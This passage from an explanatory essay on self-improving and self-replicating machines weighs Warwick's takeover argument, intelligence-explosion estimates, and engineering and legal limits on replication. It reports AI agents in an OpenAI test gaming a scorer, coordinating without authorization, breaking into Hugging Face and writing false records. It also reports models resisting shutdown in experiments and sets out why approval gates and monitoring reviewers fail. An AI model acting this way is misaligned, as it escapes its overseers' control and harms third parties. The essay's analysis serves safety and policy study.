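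To estimate how close companies are to the threshold, the paper spreads the self-reported fourfold gain in productivity over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. The product is then 0.56, so each extra point would eventually lead to another 0.56 of a point, and the total would level off at about 2.3 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

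"Stop" here applies only to the extra push from feedback. If companies keep adding researchers and computers, progress continues.

The estimate is useful mainly for showing what to measure, because small changes to its inputs reverse the result. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every part of development is counted. That would roughly double the return on research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% average. The gain per point may also have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of them added 17%. But a twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range, gives only 4% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out acceleration in the near future.

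Even a product above 1 might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and further progress would then depend on the other. The paper calls this kind of short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. It also considers the possibility that progress accelerates only on tasks that a computer can easily check, such as mathematics and code, and is much slower elsewhere.

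*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic result from a simulation, in which fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This doesn't contradict the other paper, which Halperin also worked on, because the simulation assumes full automation, which companies are still far from by Anthropic's figures. Ord's point about generation time also applies to the simulation, since growth can't become infinite if each round takes some minimum time. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

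### The warning of September 2026

The paper that GovAI summarizes warns that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, and urges governments to prepare. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

They reason that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI systems. Developers can copy an AI that does research and run the copies in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more workers. If these copies help build better successors, the workforce grows again. Copying and improvement reinforce each other in this argument, which Good's argument didn't require.

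A thousand times as many researchers would make fewer than a thousand times as many discoveries, because they would duplicate each other's work and compete for the same computers. Economists often model this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up research about 32 times, or less if there weren't enough computing power for the extra experiments.

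The authors present an intelligence explosion as a possibility. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, they accept that limited hardware, research tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. The report also says that the company researchers signed in a personal capacity. These researchers have access to evidence that others lack, but the summary relies on the companies' published figures.

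Better data would narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI models for research, or on how that compares with their spending on people and experiments. They ask companies to publish these figures, and suggest randomized trials that would give research teams different amounts of labour and computing power.

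## The argument that such machines would escape human control

Warwick's warning did not depend on an intelligence explosion like the one Good described. He gave it in pieces from 1995 onwards, in interviews, articles and a popular book, and the pieces fit together roughly like this:

1. Machines that learn do things nobody programmed them to do.
2. They can pass on what they learn to other machines without people.
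3. Machines will become more intelligent than people.
4. Some machines will change in ways that favour their own survival, and those machines will resist when people try to switch them off.
5. Intelligence is what keeps people in charge of the planet, so people will lose control to the machines.

In *March of the Machines*, Warwick (1997) called for an anti-proliferation treaty. Each step in the argument that such machines would escape human control is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. A computer worm, for example, can be very hard to get rid of without being intelligent.

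### Doing what nobody programmed

In *Professor cyborg*, a 1999 Salon profile, Warwick said the Reading robots matter because they learn and adapt, and so "aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do". He expected later robots to reprogram and rebuild themselves.

Warwick was right that nobody typed in Happy's 45 probabilities, but people had chosen the nine actions those probabilities applied to. The publisher's description of a later edition, *March of the Machines* (2004), goes much further, claiming that his robots "behave as they wish" towards people. A robot that picks its next action by a weighted random draw has no wishes in any ordinary sense.

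John Durant complained about this kind of language when he reviewed the book for the *New Statesman* in April 1997. His example was Warwick's suggestion that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after beating him in the first game. Deep Blue also shows why unprogrammed behaviour need not be dangerous. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but it could only choose legal ones.

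Durant thought computers were expressions of human power: "we use the machines; they don't use us." Medvedev and Aldasheva argued similarly in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000, calling machines man-made organs that extend what people can do. This is a fair account of why people build machines, but a machine may still do things its builders didn't intend. The coding agent that removed the markers its researchers relied on was also a tool, and it had far more than nine actions to choose from. The importance of this step in Warwick's argument therefore depends on how much a machine can do.

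### Passing it on without people

The best test so far of machines working together without instruction came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of them and told each to exploit one particular weakness in a target program. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many of them found a way to communicate, and hundreds went on to break into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

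OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, study the records for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

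In one test, agents had to break into targets through a specified weakness, but an estimated 30 to 40% of the targets could not be broken into that way. An agent with one of these targets asked for help on a board that other agents could see. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, the first agent handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. The newer agent began to divide up the work, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents gave up their chance of passing the test so that others could learn from the attempt.

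The agents attacked Hugging Face only because they hoped to find clues on its servers about an automated scorer. They had already worked out within hours how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scoring did not examine those records, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers.

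Nobody told the agents to set up a message board, give each other orders or attack a company. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's report as saying that agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it, although they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

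This supports Warwick far better than his own demonstration did. Bashful could send only messages whose meanings people had fixed, but the agents could write anything, including programs for other agents to run. They also developed their own conventions for names, questions and replies, and later a way to sign messages, after some agents had impersonated others. Warwick had told Salon that robots would create their own languages. The agents mostly wrote heavily abbreviated English, which isn't a new language but is hard for an outsider to follow.

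"Without instruction" still needs qualification. Wijk and colleagues mention that the agents' training had in some cases included collaboration with other agents, which might explain why they took orders from each other so readily, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate this. If that is the explanation, the agents carried a trained habit into a setting where nobody wanted it. People had also set the impossible tasks, and the agents were still trying to pass the test they had been given.

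The group of agents grew by recruiting agents that already existed, so the incident was not self-replication. OpenAI launched the agents, including further batches on 10 and 11 July, and the agent that took over the work was not a copy made by the first one.

It isn't a clear example of self-improvement either. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have managed, but the gains they describe were in shared notes and tools, and there is no sign that the agents changed their models' weights. The investigation covered seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the design of the test contributed. None of these was about copying or self-improvement, so we can't tell from the investigation whether the agents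 attempted either. The attack took place entirely in software, so it provides little evidence about robots.

Also, no one fully knows what happened. The records were so large that the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, and these made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records contained false entries that the agents had created. The investigators found only small, obvious tests among these entries, but could not rule out subtler ones.

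### Becoming more intelligent than people

Warwick (1997) argues in *Come in humans, your time is up* that people dominate other animals through intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. He writes that machines will overtake us because they have advantages that brains lack, such as being able to spread their decision-making over a network. In the Salon profile, he also lists speed, memory and the ability to sense things like X-rays and ultraviolet light.

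Don Braben, reviewing the book for *New Scientist* in May 1997, objected that Warwick never clearly defines intelligence. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the revised edition, makes the objection more precise. It argues that Warwick mostly treats intelligence as the power to dominate, which makes it trivially true that a more intelligent machine would dominate us. If intelligence instead means skill at solving problems, the claim becomes empirical, but the most intelligent party would not necessarily be in charge.

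Warwick's own article contains a good counterexample. He imagines a human born with 1,000 times the normal brain power, and says other people could deal with the threat by dropping this person into the Thames at night. The more intelligent person loses because the others have more physical power. In Christopher's *Kevin Warwick*, an undated interview, Warwick adds the missing condition that intelligence must be "coupled with the power to do something about it".

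That makes the argument more plausible, but it also means that much of the danger comes from what people connect the machine to, rather than from its mind. Warwick's example is a defence system that launches missiles automatically. If the enemy has one too, each side has a reason to let its system fire first, and a side that keeps a person involved in the decision may be too slow. This is one of his better arguments, and it would hold even if the machines were fast but not especially clever.

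Other AI researchers mostly attacked Warwick's predictions. In December 2000, after the Royal Institution chose him to give its Christmas Lectures for children, the committee of Britain's oldest and largest AI society publicly objected. Writing on the committee's behalf in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) said that Warwick did not speak for the field and that most AI researchers did not share his predictions. Colton called him a "computologer", someone who draws on computer science as an astrologer draws on astronomy. He used the same word for Roger Penrose, who held that computers would never be intelligent.

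The committee had a point about publicity, but Colton cites no survey of researchers, and he says that the society's members preferred not to make long-term predictions. Their reluctance to predict isn't evidence that there is no danger. Expert opinion has also shifted since then, as the warning that Hinton, Bengio and others signed in September 2026 shows. According to Times Higher Education, Warwick replied that it is arrogant to say humans will always be superior in intelligence. He was right to object to "always", but his objection doesn't support any particular date.

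### Warwick's dates

Warwick gave dates, and several have passed. The earliest comes from a September 1995 talk that Connor (1995) reported in *Machines 'could take over planet'*. The two from 1996 come from the Reuters story, copied by Blanco-Losada, about the Buffalo demonstration. The two from 1997 appeared in the publisher's text for *March of the Machines*, so the wording may not be Warwick's.

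| Made in | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A computer matches some human thinking abilities within 50 years | 2045 | Met early, though "some" is a low bar |
| 1995 | Machines could begin to take over by the end of the next century | 2100 | Open |
| 1996 | "All right for the next 10 years", then worrying | 2006 | Too vague to score |
| 1996 | Possible apocalyptic consequences after 15 to 20 years | From 2011–2016 | None so far |
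| 1997 | Robots with the brain power of cats within five years | 2002 | Wrong |
| 1997 | Robots more intelligent than humans in 10 to 50 years | 2007–2047 | Open |
| 1999 | Computers with about the power of human brains in 20 to 30 years | 2019–2029 | Depends on the measure |

The forecast about cats is the clearest failure. The best-known household robot of 2002 was the first Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that turned away when it bumped into furniture. Its abilities were much closer to Happy's than to a cat's. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 still could not program a four-legged robot to bring back a beach ball.

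The forecast also assumed that machines would match the abilities of insects first, then cats, then people. Instead, computer programs learned to write essays and code before any robot could move through a house as well as a cat, so anyone who waited for a catlike robot before taking AI seriously would have missed most of its progress.

Warwick's forecast of possible catastrophe is harder to judge because he said it "could" happen and gave no end date, but it is still a poor forecast. In September 1995 he said a takeover could begin by the end of the twenty-first century, and 14 months later he warned that an apocalypse might be only 15 years away. Two robots learning to avoid a cardboard wall did not justify bringing the date forward by so much. None of this refutes the argument, which doesn't depend on when the machines arrive.

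### Resisting shutdown

Warwick's simplest argument that machines would resist human control is that a machine as intelligent as a person "will decide it doesn't want to be ordered around" (quoted in Nelson, 1997, *The rise of robo sapiens*). He assumes what he needs to show, because we can't infer what a machine will want from its intelligence alone.

His book has a better argument, based on selection, that doesn't assume machines want anything. Suppose people run 1,000 machines, and ten happen to have a quirk that prevents people from switching them off. If people switch off half of the remaining machines without the quirk each year, fewer than eight of the original 990 are left after seven years, and the ten with the quirk are in the majority.

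But there are still only ten of them, and their number would grow only if they copied themselves or people built more. People also tend to notice a machine that they can't switch off, and they stop making that model. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the related objection in *Scientific American* in 2019 that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that an AI system designed by people need not have one. But developers can select only against faults they notice, so their choices could also favour machines that resist only when nobody is testing them.

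Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* argued that even a machine that didn't evolve and has no wish to live has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Omohundro concluded that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, break into other computers and copy itself. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to do the same intermediate things, including staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and gathering resources.

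A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose finishing a task is worth *V* to the machine, resistance succeeds with probability *q*, and the machine counts resistance itself as a cost *c*. If shutdown is worth nothing to it, it does better by resisting whenever

*q* × *V* > *c*

With *V* = 10, *q* = 0.6 and *c* = 0, resisting is worth 6 and complying is worth 0, so the machine resists even though it puts no value on its own existence. If its designers manage to raise *c* to 8, resisting is worth −2 and the machine complies.

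Supporters of the argument say that, for most goals, a machine would do better by staying on. Suppose a machine could bring about ten outcomes, one of which is being switched off, and its goal ranks them at random. Being off would then be the best outcome for only one goal in ten. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind for a class of simplified environments.

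One objection is that developers train models to follow instructions, including instructions to stop, rather than giving them random goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned the argument even for random goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he found that an agent with such goals is more likely to make some kinds of choice, such as ones that keep more options open. But he found no general bias towards self-preservation, and only weak support for Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the likely result.

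Since 2025, researchers have tested actual language models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model had a simple task that a shutdown would interrupt. Several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates varied greatly between models and with the wording and position of the instruction.

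BlueDot Impact published a small independent replication in which OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15% of runs. The replication had only 100 runs, so the true rate could easily be between 8% and 22%, but the effect is hard to dismiss.

The harder question is why the models do it. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials for each version. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* gives these results:

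| Situation | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning arrives partway through some maths problems | 7% |
| Instructions also say beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even looking at some files first, so the other 93% in the top row were not all sabotage. The bottom three rows matter most because, if the model had been protecting its own existence, the threat to wipe it should have made a difference, and so should a shutdown after the task was done. The team concluded that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. In the formula, clear priority raises *c*, and finishing the task reduces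 *V* to zero.

In the discussion under the post, a commenter objected that this is what Omohundro's argument predicts. In the commenter's view, the model reasoned that shutdown would interfere with its task, and complied only because it currently gives more weight to explicit instructions. The commenter added that developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut, and that training on longer tasks may strengthen this kind of reasoning. One of the researchers answered that reasoning about a single task is different from a general tendency to avoid shutdown, and that the experiment gives no evidence of the latter. Both can be right. The results support the claim that an unfinished task can lead a model to resist shutdown, but not Warwick's picture of a machine that wants to be free.

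Even 100% compliance in 1,000 trials would not rule out resistance. If the true rate of resistance were 0.3%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 trials, yet a million shutdowns would include about 3,000 failures. Schlatter and colleagues' clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Google DeepMind found the same when it tried their wording. Many real jobs, such as keeping a website running, also have no end point after which a shutdown would not interrupt the work. However, Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so its behaviour may not show what it would do if it treated the threat as real.

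### Whether people would lose control

Warwick also thought the off switch would fail even if machines didn't resist, because people would depend on them too much to turn them off. *The latest in silicon implants* (Swain, 1998) reports his challenge to imagine switching off the internet or the computers that run the stock market, on which people already depend. In wartime, he argued, a country that switched off its automatic defences would leave itself open to attack.

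Usually, though, people need to stop only one program or disconnect a few machines, as some sites did during the Morris worm outbreak. Switching machines off becomes more disruptive as people hand over more work to them, but this dependence doesn't make it impossible.

Medvedev and Aldasheva called Warwick's predictions "grossly exaggerated". They expected people to program AI systems with human goals, compared the occasional failure to a human maniac, and said people could use other machines against any that rebelled. Andrew agreed with the last point. He argued that a breakaway group of machines would face people aided by loyal machines, which made a takeover look less likely. He worried more about machines speeding up disasters people cause themselves, through war, side effects nobody wants to admit, or reliance on a system with a hidden fault.

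Warwick's remedy was to connect human brains to computers so that people could keep up with machines. Durant wondered why Warwick kept building robots if he believed his thesis.

At Hugging Face, people did regain control. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended their runs, probably without warning. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest, and some of them responded by waiting. But the agents had been on the message board for more than three days before the mass stop, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

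This incident also makes the comparison with a maniac look weaker. A violent person seldom persuades nine out of ten colleagues to join in within a day. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal OpenAI model, so a disposition that led one to join was likely to lead the others to join too. A fault in a model shared by a fleet of robots similarly affects every robot in the fleet.

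This is also a problem for the idea of loyal machines. The investigators needed AI agents to read the records and used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They noticed no case of it lying to them, but were not confident they would have detected one.

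## Technical and legal limits on machines that change machines

Engineers have proposed limits on where machines can be built, what copies can inherit and which changes a machine will accept. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, consider robots that reproduce and evolve in the physical world, and describe three dangers:

- **Multiplication:** robots become so numerous that they use up space, energy or raw materials, as a swarm of locusts strips a region of its crops.
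- **Maladaptation:** selection for a task favours behaviour that harms people, such as taking houses apart for the stones or cutting up car tyres for the rubber.
- **Domination:** robots become so much better than people at judging situations that they end up arranging people's lives, as a parent does for a child.

The first two dangers require no more intelligence than an animal has. Domination doesn't require copying or evolution, because people could hand their decisions to a single machine that never changes, so limits on reproduction do little to prevent it.

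### One place to build robots

Eiben and colleagues suggest allowing robots to reproduce only in a central plant. Computers could still combine and alter designs freely, because a design can't hurt anyone until it is built. The plant's staff could delete designs that fail a safety test, screen each new robot before release, limit the number built each day, and shut down the plant in an emergency.

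Shutting the plant stops the robots from multiplying, but those already outside keep working, even if they have faults. Relying on a central plant also gives up the fast growth that makes self-replication attractive. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) rejects a central plant as impractical for self-replicating machines on the Moon. If every machine builds two more in each generation, one machine becomes 3<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.6 million, after 13 generations. A plant that makes 100 a day would need about 44 years to build as many. Eiben co-wrote both papers, but they concern different projects. Building in one place does little harm to a project meant to produce better robots, but it removes most of the benefit of self-replication when the goal is to cover the Moon with industry.

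Eiben and colleagues think it very unlikely that robots would reproduce outside the plant. They think robots are more likely to evolve to stop reporting what they do, and suggest a compulsory data recorder like those in aircraft. People might also grow fond of robots with big eyes or pleasant sounds and hesitate to switch them off. If people keep appealing robots running for longer, those robots have more chances to reproduce, even if no robot plans this.

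### Instructions and supplies from outside

Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture removes the stored building instructions from von Neumann's machine. Freitas and Merkle explain that an outside source sends the instructions one by one, so the replicator is in effect remote-controlled. Copying stops when the transmitter stops. A damaged machine also can't pass on altered instructions, because it doesn't carry any. But whoever controls the transmitter controls the copying, and a mistake in the broadcast goes into every new machine.

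Keeping an AI model's weights on its developer's computers has a similar effect, which is why the Claude agents in the Palisade experiment could not copy themselves.

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, began drafting guidelines in 1999 for hypothetical machines that would build products molecule by molecule. The guidelines include broadcast control and state that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. They also recommend encrypted instructions, built-in expiry dates and records of every copy. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, admits that a skilled and determined adversary could get around most such controls. Broadcast control, for example, can be defeated by building a replicator that carries its own description on board.

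Another option is to keep a machine's closure below 100% on purpose by making it depend on a material it can't find for itself. Ellery and Eiben propose two such materials for their lunar machines. The machines need salt to make silicone plastics, clear glass and some magnets, and it would come from Earth because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. A group of metals, including tungsten and nickel, would come only from central mines near the lunar south pole. Withholding either would stop further copying. The salt control would not work on Mars, and stockpiles and recycling weaken both controls. If a factory recovers 95% of the salt it uses, the amount needed for one machine without recycling is enough for about 20.

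### Copies that do not evolve

Ellery and Eiben also want to keep copying errors from accumulating. The simplest method stores every bit of the description three times and takes a majority vote. If each stored bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong about three times in a trillion. For a description of a billion bits, voting reduces the expected number of errors per copy from 1,000 to 0.003. More efficient codes, like those spacecraft use, add check bits instead of storing everything three times.

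The error rate has to be very low because the population is large. A million machines with a billion bits each hold 10<sup>15</sup> bits in total. Ellery and Eiben say space systems routinely achieve one error per billion bits, which would leave about one error in each machine. At the rate they consider desirable, one per 10<sup>15</sup> bits, the whole population would have about one error. The Foresight guidelines add encryption of the description as a second defence, so that any copying error turns it into nonsense that cannot produce a working machine.

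Error correction preserves any fault in the original design, and it doesn't limit the number of copies. Ellery and Eiben therefore suggest a counter that ends each line of descent after a set number of generations. The counter needs extra protection, because a machine that lost it could leave more descendants than the machines that still had it.

Learning could still change the machines, so the plan also fixes the weights of their neural networks and lets them receive messages but not send any to each other. These rules would have prevented Bashful from teaching Happy. But circuits made on the Moon would vary, so each would need some adjustment to its weights after manufacture. Ellery and Eiben call this conflict a quandary and do not resolve it.

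They doubt that anyone could safely allow learning and evolution while steering them, because "partial control is more dangerous than no control" if it creates an illusion of safety. The warning is fair when this illusion leads people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. As a general rule, it would also count against their own plan, which combines several imperfect controls.

### Signed and staged updates

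Most machines in use today change through software updates. A digital signature lets a robot check where an update came from. The maker calculates the signature from the update's contents and a secret key, and the robot checks it with a matching public key, which can't produce new signatures. If anyone alters the update, the check fails and the robot rejects it. The Unitree flaw allowed an infected robot to install software on its neighbours. A signature check could prevent this if the check itself had no flaws, but it couldn't stop the maker from signing a faulty update or a thief from using a stolen key.

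A company can limit the damage from its own mistakes by updating a few robots first. Suppose it has 10,000 robots, and a faulty update gives each updated robot a 1 in 500 chance of an accident every day. The company discovers the fault at the first accident and needs one more day to restore the old software.

| | Sent to all 10,000 | Sent to 1% first |
|---|---|---|
| Robots with the fault | 10,000 | 100 |
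| Average accidents per day | 20 | 0.2 |
| Average wait for the first accident | About an hour | 5 days |
| Average accidents before the old software is back | 21 | 1.2 |

This works only if the company waits long enough. The fault has an 18% chance of causing an accident among the 100 robots on the first day and a 94% chance within two weeks.

A rarer fault would probably go unnoticed in the trial. If it causes one accident per 100,000 robot-days, the chance of seeing it in two weeks is 1.4%, yet the full fleet would have an accident every ten days on average. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the trial would need about 300,000 robot-days, or more than eight years with 100 robots. It therefore makes sense to widen the release in steps and keep monitoring the robots after the last step. The first 100 robots also need to work in the same range of places as the rest. For example, a trial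 in a warehouse without glass doors won't show that the new software mistakes glass doors for openings.

Releasing an update in stages does harm when the update fixes a dangerous fault. If the old software gives each robot a 1 in 500 chance of an accident each day, withholding the repair from 9,900 robots for two weeks would lead to about 277 accidents. An urgent repair may therefore justify a much shorter trial.

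Restoring the old software is quick if each robot keeps a copy in a separate part of its memory. But this doesn't repair what a robot has broken or remove the data it has shared with other robots. If the 100 robots sent their experience to a shared model during the trial, the company also has to find and remove those records. An attacker could also use the restore feature to reinstall an old version with a known flaw, so robots should reject versions that the maker has withdrawn.

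### Approval gates

An approval gate stops a change or a copy until a person, or a check that people have set, allows it. Examples are the decision to extend an update from 100 robots to 10,000, and Eiben and colleagues' screening of new robots. They suggest building in a disposition not to reproduce outside the plant, but evolution could remove it, so someone would have to check every new robot for it.

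A gate fails if a machine can get around it, for example by editing its own files. It also fails if the reviewer can't recognize a bad change, as with the number lists that passed on a preference for owls. Even a competent reviewer can run out of time. If AI agents propose 200 changes a day and a proper review takes half an hour, reviewing them all takes 100 hours. Two people working eight hours each would have less than five minutes for each change, and would probably approve most of them on trust.

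### European law

Some of these ideas are becoming legal duties. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Its higher-risk categories include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. An outside body has to assess products in these categories, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products*.

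The categories cover only learning systems that perform a safety function. They would include software that learns to recognize people and stops a robot arm when someone comes near, but not a robot that learns to grip objects and relies on a fixed sensor to stop it. The list has no category for machines that copy themselves.

Manufacturers must also assess the foreseeable hazards of the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour before selling it. This requirement covers planned learning but doesn't clearly cover unintended changes. The regulation exempts research machines designed for temporary use in laboratories, which would probably have included the Reading robots.

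The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers most machine-learning components, even those that stop learning before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek sells certification, so it would benefit from this reading. The term more naturally describes a system that keeps changing. The choice between these readings matters for fleets, because each robot may run fixed weights between updates.

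The EU's AI Act deals with continued learning more directly. If a high-risk AI system keeps learning after sale, its provider has to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort what it learns next. Changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't require a new assessment. The maker of a robot like Happy could declare in advance that its 45 probabilities would change, but an undeclared tenth action would be much harder to fit within that exception.

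In July 2026 the European Union took machinery out of the direct reach of most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. Eurogip's *Machinery regulation 2023 1230 what the digital omnibus on AI changes* explains that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's main high-risk duties, so the dates are now:

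| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in certain other regulated products; deadline for the matching machinery rules |

For up to 18 months, a robot with a safety system that learns may need an outside assessment even though the detailed AI requirements for machinery do not yet exist.

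The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of serious risk. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these models names self-replication and self-improvement as possible causes of a loss of human control. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess and reduce that risk, but signing is voluntary, and the amending law of July 2026 describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Neither the Act nor the code bans a model from copying itself.

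### Treaties, principles and red lines

Warwick called for a stronger measure in 1997, an anti-proliferation treaty. His publisher's summary describes it as a way to stop robots from treating people as people treat animals, but doesn't specify what the treaty would forbid. Choosing what to forbid is difficult. A ban on robots that teach each other would have covered Happy and Bashful, but no robot that existed then would have fallen under a ban on robots more intelligent than people.

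The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California, call for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The principles allow such systems under supervision but don't specify what the supervision should be.

In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, proposed as a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. On a strict reading, every copy needs its own approval, and the Palisade experiment crossed the line because the copies went from Canada to India without human help after the first instruction. A looser reading would treat that instruction as approval for the whole chain. A usable rule would have to specify whether approval covers a single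 copy or also every later copy made from it.

Neither statement is legally binding, and nor is the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026.

### Arguments over whether to impose limits

In Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, the roboticist Hod Lipson says runaway copying isn't a problem as long as people have to make the robots' parts. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins says the idea of a robot takeover "doesn't keep me up at night", though he notes that researchers are working on safeguards. Lipson's argument holds for the physical replicators built so far, but it doesn't apply to software, which needs no parts.

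Eiben and colleagues reply that it will probably be too late to start once the problems appear. Freitas and Merkle want laws against any replicator that could survive mutation, evolve, or compete with living things for resources, but they support developing safe replicators rather than banning self-replication altogether.

Limits can delay useful work. Freitas and Merkle cite a US ban on using genetically engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories, which set back the use of bacteria to clean up oil by a few years. Researchers then developed effective bacteria without genetic engineering, and field tests in 1988 removed oil at about a fifth of the cost of earlier methods. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the Foresight guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but pointed out that people could relax them later, as they had relaxed the rules for recombinant DNA. Relaxing rules would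 be much easier than recalling a replicator that can live without human supplies.

Jacobstein objects to strict bans mainly because careful developers would obey them and reckless ones would not. He argues that even a ban that is 99.99% effective leaves someone free to build the dangerous version, and that countries violated the treaty against biological weapons on a massive scale from the start. His argument is strong if one escaped replicator could multiply without help, but weaker if every copy needs rare parts or a large factory, because then a ban that stops most builders also stops most copies.

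Jacobstein argues that nuclear controls have partly worked because the raw material is scarce, whereas advanced nanotechnology could use carbon, which is everywhere. AI falls somewhere in between. The largest models need many expensive processors, which governments can try to track, but a model that copied itself in the Palisade tests ran on just one processor.
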